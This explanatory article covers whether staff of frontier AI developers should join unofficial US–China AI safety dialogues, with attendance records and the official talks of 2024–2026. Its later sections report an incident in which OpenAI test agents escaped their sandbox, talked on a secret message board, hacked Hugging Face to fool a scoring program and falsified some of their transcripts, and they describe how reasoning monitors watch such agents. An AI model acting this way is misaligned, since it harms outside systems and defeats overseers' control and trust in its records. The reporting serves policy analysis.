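# Frontier AI company staff in unofficial US–China safety dialogues

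## What unofficial US–China AI dialogues are and why company attendance is disputed

An unofficial US–China dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) is a private meeting where Americans and Chinese discuss the dangers of AI without committing their governments. These dangers include hackers using AI tools to attack infrastructure, AI helping people build biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) escaping their operators' control. Think tanks and universities run many of the meetings, and the participants are usually former officials and outside experts. Some meetings, such as those in Geneva in 2023, have also included employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. People disagree about whether including them is wise.

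Diplomats sort contacts between rival states by track. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings of non-officials, who speak for themselves and commit no government. Track 1.5 meetings are also unofficial but include serving officials, who speak in a private capacity. Company researchers count as non-officials, so they could attend either kind of unofficial meeting without changing its type, although Chinese firms' ties to the state make their researchers' status less clear.

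Participants in these dialogues attend in a personal capacity, so their words bind neither their employer nor their government. They also commonly meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they heard but forbids them to reveal who said it or whom that person works for. Suppose a researcher at an AI company remarks that her employer's tests miss a certain kind of failure. Her remark is not an admission by the company, and a Chinese professor who was present may repeat the point in Beijing if he leaves out her name and the company's. The conventions protect her, but they do not stop him and the other listeners from learning about the gap in the tests.

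A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times counted OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major American contenders. Elon Musk's xAI also belongs on that list. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer, and it competes with Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Company staff are a frontier developer's current employees, including researchers, policy staff and executives. Someone who left OpenAI for a university last year attends as an outside expert, even if she knows much of what current staff know.

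### How an unofficial meeting is meant to have an effect

An unofficial meeting cannot decide anything, so any effect it has is indirect. A convener picks the subject and draws up the guest list, including whether to invite someone from Anthropic or DeepSeek. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, runs one on economics that also covers AI, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs several more.

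The participants then work through a problem together, sometimes over years. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, joined several of these discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a September 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, she said that people speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economics dialogue, told NPR that the talks help people in policy circles understand each side's red lines and how each side makes decisions. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, emphasized new ideas more. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he described a place to explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, with governments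 free to deny any part in the result.

Afterwards, participants take the ideas home to officials, who may adopt or ignore them. Edelman argued that officials welcome the help because they have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies of their own. Company staff can also take ideas to their employers, the private companies that build AI. A researcher who hears that Chinese colleagues test for a danger her own team has overlooked can raise it with that team the following week, without any government action. This route hardly exists in older Track II subjects such as nuclear disarmament, where states own the weapons.

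Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat, gave NPR an example of an idea moving from unofficial to official talks. Direct talks between the two militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. At the time, Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. She and her colleagues used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. At a summit in Woodside, California, in 2023, Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to restore the military dialogue. In this case the idea began inside a government, which used the unofficial meetings to learn what the other side might accept. Beran is the incoming president of the National Committee, so she has reason to think well of such meetings, but her account is specific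 and she was on the official side during the events she describes.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told NPR that years of quiet Track II work were necessary for the two presidents' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This larger claim is harder to check, since the two leaders might have reached such a simple pledge without help. Neither example depended on knowledge that only a company holds. Diplomats and generals know enough to discuss the level of a military meeting or who may authorise a launch, but they know much less about how to test a new model for dangerous abilities.

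Track II talks also have limits that don't depend on who attends. Kennedy said they can buy time and prepare the ground, but need some support from both governments and cannot make up for missing leadership. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages with them less than earlier administrations did. Ideas from unofficial meetings need officials willing to take them up, and for most of the past three years official talks on AI have offered few opportunities for that.

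### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

At Woodside the two sides also held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, and the leaders authorised a follow-up diplomatic effort. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

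Others put the failure down to preparation. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" and said that each side came with its own idea of the agenda. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributed the mismatch to the choice of delegates, writing that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Hass and Singer both work at American think tanks, and a Chinese delegate might describe the day differently. If Singer is right, a technical discussion could not have taken place in Geneva, whatever the two governments wanted, because only the American delegation had people equipped for it.

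The nuclear agreement followed in Peru in November 2024. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems, alarmed both governments. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of AI safety talks.

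US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the American side proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that touch national security. The AI exchange was part of wider consultations on economics and trade, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Economic officials are therefore in charge, and they must get their technical knowledge from others.

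Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington. According to the Chinese statement, reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House described much the same outcome but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, as the leader in the field, it did not want to open its work to China.

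Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced friendly statements but little written agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), another NPR report,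 notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would be the meeting's most definite result, but it rests on his word, since no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

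The incident channel had not advanced much either. Its scope and operation were still unclear on the day of the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the summit, Washington had announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue and said the two teams had been discussing its agenda and participants.

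None of these announcements gives companies a place in the talks. Edelman pointed out that "intergovernmental" in United Nations usage generally means that companies and civil society do not take part, and the US–China talks have so far followed that pattern. On 23 September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, made their case at the UN Security Council instead. Amodei asked for a global alert system and Altman for fast, shared reporting of incidents. It is still unclear who would be at each end of the US–China channel, as Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, told the news agency AFP.

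### What is in dispute

The case for including company staff has grown stronger as the official agenda has become more technical. Developers test their own models before release, and Singer considers them the world's foremost experts on the products they build. He wants the US government to work closely with them, partly because they can recognise when a discussion of testing is about to reveal intellectual property or information that bears on national security. An incident channel would also need company staff. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had to ask OpenAI what had happened before they could reassure Beijing.

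Singer's advice is about how a government should prepare, and it does not follow that the same experts should join talks with Chinese counterparts. Their proposals could be sincere and still benefit their employers. Singer himself warns officials to keep the companies' own interests in mind, and Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the requirements of the testing and verification regime that Amodei and Altman favour.

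Company staff would also bring secrets that they might reveal. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese participants can presumably learn about American ones in the same way. The worry is that talking about safety could spread knowledge that helps others build more powerful AI, which is known as capabilities diffusion. Singer would rule out some subjects, including the methods that testers use to make a model disclose sensitive data. The staff who know those methods best could contribute most to a conversation about testing, but they could also reveal the most through a careless answer.

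Company staff would also meet rivals at these dialogues. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. An American researcher might end up explaining her company's safeguards to an employee of a firm she suspects of trying to get around them.

Conveners have three options. They can include company staff as ordinary participants, which makes sense if staff have knowledge that the discussion needs and that former employees, academics and government testers cannot supply. They can exclude staff and rely on those other experts, which is better if staff may say too little to be useful, or if the harm from their leaks and bias outweighs the value of their knowledge. Or they can include staff but limit the subjects, the roles or the form of the meeting, which works only if staff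 can still contribute something useful under rules strict enough to protect secrets.

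## Which company staff have attended and which have stayed away

Many organisers of unofficial dialogues do not publish who attended. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (Kimmel, September 2026) cites a count of twelve Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, compiled by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The count does not identify the attendees. Public information about company attendance comes mainly from newspaper reports of meetings in Geneva and Singapore, and from names that the organisers of two dialogue series have published.

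### Geneva, July and October 2023

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly on Middle East conflicts, convened two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed them in January 2024, citing several people with direct knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, sent scientists and policy experts, who met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions.

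The participants shared a concern that AI could spread misinformation and weaken social cohesion. They discussed how to encourage investment in safety research and where the two sides might cooperate on technical work. The Financial Times reported that policy proposals they debated had fed into discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British government's AI summit that November. The newspaper didn't identify any proposal that a government took up, so the claim of influence is hard to check. A negotiator who was present said the meetings had gone well enough for the group to plan more. The later meetings would look at how to align AI systems with each society's laws, norms and values.

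Three large Chinese technology companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part. Google DeepMind did not attend either, but it received a briefing on the discussions. It is unclear whether the Shaikh Group invited any of these four companies, so their absence doesn't show that they refused.

The Chinese side included no company that would have had to change how it trained or released its models, which weakens one of the arguments for the meetings. A participant told the newspaper that nobody could set international standards for AI safety without agreement between "this set of actors", and that others would follow if they agreed. An agreement in Geneva would have affected ByteDance or Baidu only if the Chinese participants had persuaded the companies to adopt it or Beijing to impose it.

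The same negotiator, who asked for anonymity, said the White House and British and Chinese officials knew about the arrangements for the meetings, which newspapers called secret. The Chinese embassy in London told the Financial Times that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance, but did not comment on Geneva. The account depends on several unnamed participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere declined to comment, and none of them disputed it.

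Other outlets repeated the story without adding independent evidence, and some got the participants wrong. American and Canadian companies met Chinese academics and institutions close to the state, but Il Sole 24 Ore headlined its article *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, and Firstpost (2024) described a rare collaboration between Chinese and American technology companies.

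### Singapore, April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic staff attended a meeting in Singapore held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had given access only to the US government and about 40 other organisations. On the sidelines of the meeting, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked the Anthropic staff for Chinese access to the model, and Anthropic refused. The New York Times first reported the exchange on 12 May, the week of Trump's visit to Beijing.

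Outlets in several countries retold the story, but they differ on what the representative wanted. *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, describes a request that Anthropic change its restrictions so that China could obtain the model. *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the representative asked Anthropic executives to give the government in Beijing access. *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, on the Ukrainian technology site Highload, reports a request for access for "Beijing", which could mean China generally or its government. It would be ordinary for a think tank to ask for a ban on Chinese customers to be relaxed, but much more serious to ask an American company to give a rival government a tool for breaking into computers.

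Exame and Highload both report that the Chinese government made no official request. The White House's National Security Council was nevertheless alarmed when it learned of the conversation. According to Liberty Times, some officials in the Trump administration believed that Beijing was trying through various channels to get the most advanced American AI, and they saw the approach in Singapore as part of that effort. The reported facts are that one person from a think tank asked and the company said no, which doesn't establish whether that person spoke for Beijing.

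A defensive motive would fit the same facts, because a model that finds software flaws could help Chinese engineers repair them in the country's hospitals and banks. In the same month, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting in London recommended that developers give early access to "validated defenders" so they could fix weaknesses before a dangerous model became widely available (Tsinghua University, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). However, the scientists did not ask American companies to include defenders in China, and nothing in the three accounts indicates that the representative in Singapore made this argument. Anthropic would have had good reason to refuse even a sincere defensive request, because it could not have stopped someone from using the same access to plan attacks.

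The refusal also protected a temporary lead. Exame reported that some American officials and people in the industry believed Mythos and a new OpenAI model had extended the American lead over China from about six months to between nine months and a year. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) predicted in May that Chinese models would soon have comparable capabilities and pose comparable risks. If so, Anthropic was keeping Mythos's abilities from China for months, perhaps a year, though even months may matter a great deal to people trying to repair software before attackers find its flaws.

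No account reports that the Chinese representative learned anything from the conversation except that the request was refused. But the episode had a political effect, because a company that sends staff to a dialogue now has to expect that officials in Washington may treat a request to those staff as a security matter, even if the staff refuse immediately.

The accounts also leave open how the National Security Council found out about the request, which matters a lot to an employer deciding whether to send someone next time. If Anthropic's staff reported it, their attendance gave Washington information about what people in China wanted. If another participant passed it on, the company may have had to explain itself after officials had already formed a view.

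The organisers meant the Singapore and Geneva meetings to be private, but in both cases someone told a newspaper which companies had attended. Neither set of reports states whether the Chatham House Rule applied. Company staff would be wise to assume that their employer's attendance will become public, whatever the rules of the meeting.

### Company names on the published lists

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published the names of everyone in its delegations at a four-day meeting on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, which it convened with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund. The participants discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks off the record, then issued joint recommendations. The names and recommendations appear in the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

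The Chinese delegation had sixteen members and the American one had eight. None of the 24 gave a frontier developer as an employer.

Business people did attend. The Americans included two investors, an executive of the insurer Chubb, a partner at a consultancy and Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The Chinese included an executive of a silicon wafer maker and an official of the semiconductor industry's association. Wilson could pass on the views of technology companies without any of their employees being present, but she could not be expected to know how a particular developer tests its models.

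The delegates seem to have noticed that companies were missing, since they recommended bringing AI companies and telecommunications operators into future dialogues. They also proposed a separate high-level dialogue of "leading labs and AI safety experts" on "loss of control", meaning AI systems that escape human direction, and wanted the two governments to start talks on testing methods that would work in both countries. The text is joint, which shows that the Chinese participants accepted these proposals too. The delegates' reasons were partly commercial. They argued that government-only talks could lose touch with the needs of a growing industry and create new problems for its supply chains.

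The second set of names comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started it in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. At each meeting, the participants draft a joint statement and sign it by name. Canadians, Britons, Singaporeans and others also sign, so the series is wider than a US–China dialogue, but it offers the best run of comparable lists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists names and affiliations for the first four meetings. The table shows how many current employees of frontier developers appear on those lists and on the National Committee's.

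| Published list | People named | Staff of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 0 |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 2 (Zhipu AI, ByteDance) |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 2 (Zhipu AI, Anthropic) |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 2 (StepFun, Anthropic) |
| Digital economy dialogue, Beijing, October 2025 | 24 | 0 |

Company staff account for six of the 106 signatures on the IDAIS statements. The number has not grown since the second meeting. A second page, IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, adds one or two signatories to each of the first three statements, none of whom works for a frontier developer. The same page states that the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, so the few company staff who signed did not come as sponsors.

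Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic and an associate professor at New York University, provided both signatures from American company staff, one in Venice and one in Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta signed. The table omits Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai and advises xAI, because his main job is running the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

The Chinese company signatories are more numerous and more senior. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed in Beijing, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. The others were Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun. Li signed a public statement about catastrophic risks from AI five months after the second Geneva meeting, which ByteDance did not attend. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot signed any of the four statements.

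The Venice and Shanghai statements are also the only ones signed by staff from both American and Chinese companies. Bowman signed the Venice statement with Tang and later the Shanghai statement with Zhu. According to the reports, the company staff at Geneva and Singapore were all on the Western side.

The number of Chinese company staff depends heavily on what counts as a company. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed repeatedly. Both organizations train large models, but they are research institutions rather than companies. Including them would raise the four IDAIS totals to one, five, six and four. Former company leaders are also a borderline group. Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the series and former president of Baidu, counts here as an outside expert.

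### What the lists leave out

A signature is weaker evidence of participation than a record of attendance. People can attend without signing, perhaps because an employer's lawyers object, or sign without having spoken. The lists also don't show who declined an invitation. IDAIS does not date the affiliations, so some may be newer than the signatures. Bowman and Tang also hold university posts, and if the organisers had listed only those, Anthropic and Zhipu would not have appeared on the Venice list.

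The signature lists also leave out company people who met the scientists separately. On the second day in Beijing, after agreeing on their statement, the scientists presented its proposed red lines to Chinese officials and chief executives. In Shanghai they presented their conclusions to officials and senior executives of Chinese technology companies. Those executives heard what the scientists wanted from them, but according to IDAIS they did not help draft it. The Venice meeting had a similar second day, with policymakers as the audience.

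This arrangement matters because the signatories ask a good deal of developers. In Shanghai they called for mandatory safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after a model's release. At the fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, they asked developers to verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous cyber capabilities. They also urged developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to investigate filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four academic founders among the signatories, so it doesn't give enough information to extend the count to London.

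Company staff attended the second Geneva meeting in October 2023, and its participants published nothing. The first IDAIS meeting, held near Oxford the same month, ended in a public statement just before the British summit, but no frontier developer's employee signed it. Anyone can read that statement, whereas the only evidence of the Geneva talks' effect is what participants remember. Company attendance may not explain the difference, since a private mediator and a group of prominent scientists would probably have wanted different things from a meeting anyway.

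OpenAI is absent from the IDAIS lists, but some of its staff have attended a conference with Chinese researchers. The participant list of SCAI (2025), a Singapore government conference on AI held in April 2025, includes Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Adam Kalai, one of its research scientists. Also listed are Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who signed the IDAIS statements in Venice and Shanghai, and a researcher from Tsinghua. The list has 111 entries, with participants from many countries. A conference of that size commits an employer to less than a small meeting between two rivals does, but it also allows less sustained conversation.

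### Whether diplomats and officers dominate

The published lists show few participants from AI companies, which fits a common complaint that Track II dialogues leave little room for the industry under discussion. They don't support the related claim that foreign-policy and military specialists make up most of the participants.

Five of the eight Americans at the digital economy dialogue worked in business. The delegation's leader, Dennis Blair, is a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, although the list gives only his university post. About half the Chinese delegation came from universities and research institutes, and much of the rest from trade bodies and business. Most people on the IDAIS lists are computer scientists and academics. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Dan Baer, a former American ambassador, are the obvious diplomats among the 32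 people who signed in Shanghai.

These two series may not be typical, since one deals with economics and the other with science, and neither subject would attract many military officers. The complaint may be fairer for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security, where former officials and officers are needed more. Its organisers have a good reason to invite them, because a model tester has little to add on how two militaries should communicate in a crisis.

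Kimmel, a former US diplomat, offers some evidence that the choice of participants in a dialogue affects what they consider possible. He asked two groups to rate twelve topics for official AI talks on their importance and the chance of real progress. One group consisted of seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and the other of six people from Track II work on AI safety. Both groups broadly thought cooperation on the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue, namely nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic.

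The thirteen people surveyed came from one man's contacts and their referrals, so they can't represent either profession. Still, their disagreement is understandable. The former officials had watched China suspend talks after political crises and leave a military hotline unanswered, while people who work on AI safety think constantly about the technology's dangers. Kimmel did not survey company staff as a separate group, so his results don't show which side they would take. Staff would probably be useful on the open-source topic, since the developers control the models that would find the flaws.

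Kimmel argues that much of the important expertise lies outside policy circles, including in frontier developers, but he does not conclude that their staff must attend the talks. He suggests that Washington publish a call for comments, as it did for the US–China Board of Trade after the May summit, and ask companies and others which safety efforts would fail without the other government's involvement. Written comments would reach officials without requiring company staff to meet Chinese counterparts, although nobody in Beijing could question whoever wrote them.

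### The second half of 2026

There is little public evidence of who has attended since July 2026. Samm Sacks joined discussions that summer, but the other participants have not been publicly named. American developers' visible activity was directed at governments, most prominently in September, when Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council.

Anthropic, the American company that appears most often in the earlier evidence, may have found it harder to attend by then. Beijing rebuked the company in late August, shortly before the official talks in New York, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). After that, a Chinese institute might hesitate to host Anthropic's researchers, and Washington's reaction to the Singapore request gave the company a reason to be cautious too.

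The lack of reports is weak evidence that company staff stayed away. The first Geneva meeting stayed out of the press for about six months and the second for about three. The Singapore conversation was reported within weeks, but it involved an unusually provocative request just before a summit. An uneventful meeting between developers and Chinese researchers in September or October 2026 could easily go unreported until well into 2027.

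## What company staff know that other participants do not

Company staff can bring three things to a dialogue that an academic or a former official usually cannot. They know unpublished facts about how the newest models behave and fail. They know from experience which safeguards a company can build, how much those safeguards cost, and how much delay they cause. They can also take an idea directly to the people who decide how their employer trains and tests its models.

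How much company staff can add depends on what their companies have already published. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a good test, because the company and a group of outside investigators both wrote detailed reports about it. During an internal evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data.

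### How models behave and fail

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing the tests they ran before release. Outsiders could not have learned of the Hugging Face incident this way, because most of the hacking was done by a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI first told the public about the agents' secret message board on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A member of that team at a dialogue in June would therefore have known something important about AI agents that the professors and former diplomats there could not.

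OpenAI later let three outsiders investigate. Two were staff members of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days at the company, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and talked to nine researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

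In its first statement on the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain the solutions to the test. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Outsiders with good access can evidently explain some things better than the company first did. However, the investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse most of it, and they warned that it had made errors they might not have caught.

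The two sides also agreed that the investigators would not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and withheld some details of its training as intellectual property, and they could not run the main model themselves. METR wants future investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case only OpenAI could investigate that question. It found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. It also believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams.

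Those findings are now public, but the outside investigators did not check them. The company has kept the training details private, and it may have done the same with any similar incidents that did not harm an outsider. Published knowledge also goes out of date. Singer points out that models keep changing after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities.

Staff can also recognise when foreign results match their own. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said produced results similar to his company's. An academic could compare the two organisations' published results, but Clark was also in a position to know about Anthropic's unpublished ones.

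Singer's advice to use developers' expertise while keeping their interests in mind applies here. At OpenAI's request, the investigators considered whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, since many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. A badly designed test is a more comfortable explanation for a developer than badly trained models. OpenAI also published evidence that its own training was at fault, so the request need not have been self-serving, but a listener who heard only about the test would have missed the role of training.

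### Which safeguards work and what they cost

OpenAI ran the hacking test without the safeguards it puts on its public products. This was partly deliberate, because filters that block hacking would hide how well a model can hack. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But testers can't simply adopt that setup if they want to measure the most a model can do.

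Monitoring involves less of a trade-off because it doesn't block the abilities that testers want to measure. OpenAI has programs that read the reasoning an agent writes down as it works and raise an alarm if that reasoning looks dangerous. The company used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test. By OpenAI's own estimate, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but these monitors may be better than those it had in July.

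OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Any Chinese developer can read that rule, but someone who works under it would also know how often false alarms wake engineers and whether researchers have started asking for exemptions.

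Company staff also know more about how much safety measures cost and how long they delay research. OpenAI says its response caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research", including a pause in some training, but gives no figure. A Chinese company deciding whether to copy these measures would want to know whether they slow a project by two days or two months. An academic could estimate the computing cost of a monitor from published research, but would find it much harder to estimate how long engineers spend rebuilding a test environment.

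Experience of this kind may also be fairly safe to discuss. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists subjects that participants could discuss without helping a rival build more powerful AI or revealing how capable their own country's systems are. These include lessons from carrying out risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits, as long as nobody adds confidential technical details. A false-alarm rate seems to meet that condition, since it reveals little about how to build a better model, though an employer might still object to sharing a figure that could embarrass it.

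### A route into the company's decisions

Employees can take an idea from a dialogue back to their own teams, whereas an academic has to publish it or write to a contact at the company. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards, and they advised organisers to choose people well connected to the groups they hoped to influence.

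Outsiders can read the safety policies that developers publish, but they often can't tell who has the power to change them or how staff apply them under pressure. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to agents in the hacking test and found that the agents were using the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An employee who returned from Beijing with a better version of those rules could find out who would need to approve it.

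This benefit is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. The public accounts of the Geneva and Singapore meetings mention no safeguard that a company adopted because its staff attended.

### If an agent broke into a server in the other country

Suppose an agent that an American company is testing escapes and breaks into a Chinese hospital's server. An American safety researcher from a frontier developer, an academic who studies AI and a former diplomat are discussing the case with Chinese counterparts. They need to work out how anyone would detect the intrusion, how investigators would attribute it to the right company, and how one government would warn the other.

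The hospital might well notice before the company did. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by 16 July, whereas OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July about the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours. The commercial models it tried first would not process the attack commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

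The academic could explain all this to the Chinese participants and suggest that hospitals have a suitable model ready. The company researcher could tell them which alarms a developer has on its side and during which tests it turns them off. The former diplomat would have little to say about detection, except to ask how serious an alarm must be before someone tells a government.

Attribution would depend much more on the company. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent ran on, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies linked the attack to OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face login credentials in files the agents had stored, and warned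 Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that its own records contained the name of an OpenAI server.

The companies each held part of the evidence and were able to compare it because they already did business with each other. A Chinese hospital would probably not send its security logs to an American AI company. The company researcher could say which records her employer keeps, how quickly staff can search them and how reliable they are. Reliability would be a problem, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

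The agents' written reasoning might be the best evidence that no human had ordered the attack, but Chinese officials would have to take the company's word that the record was complete. The academic could propose that independent experts examine it, as METR and Redwood did, although Beijing might not accept an inquiry if the company could remove confidential material from the report.

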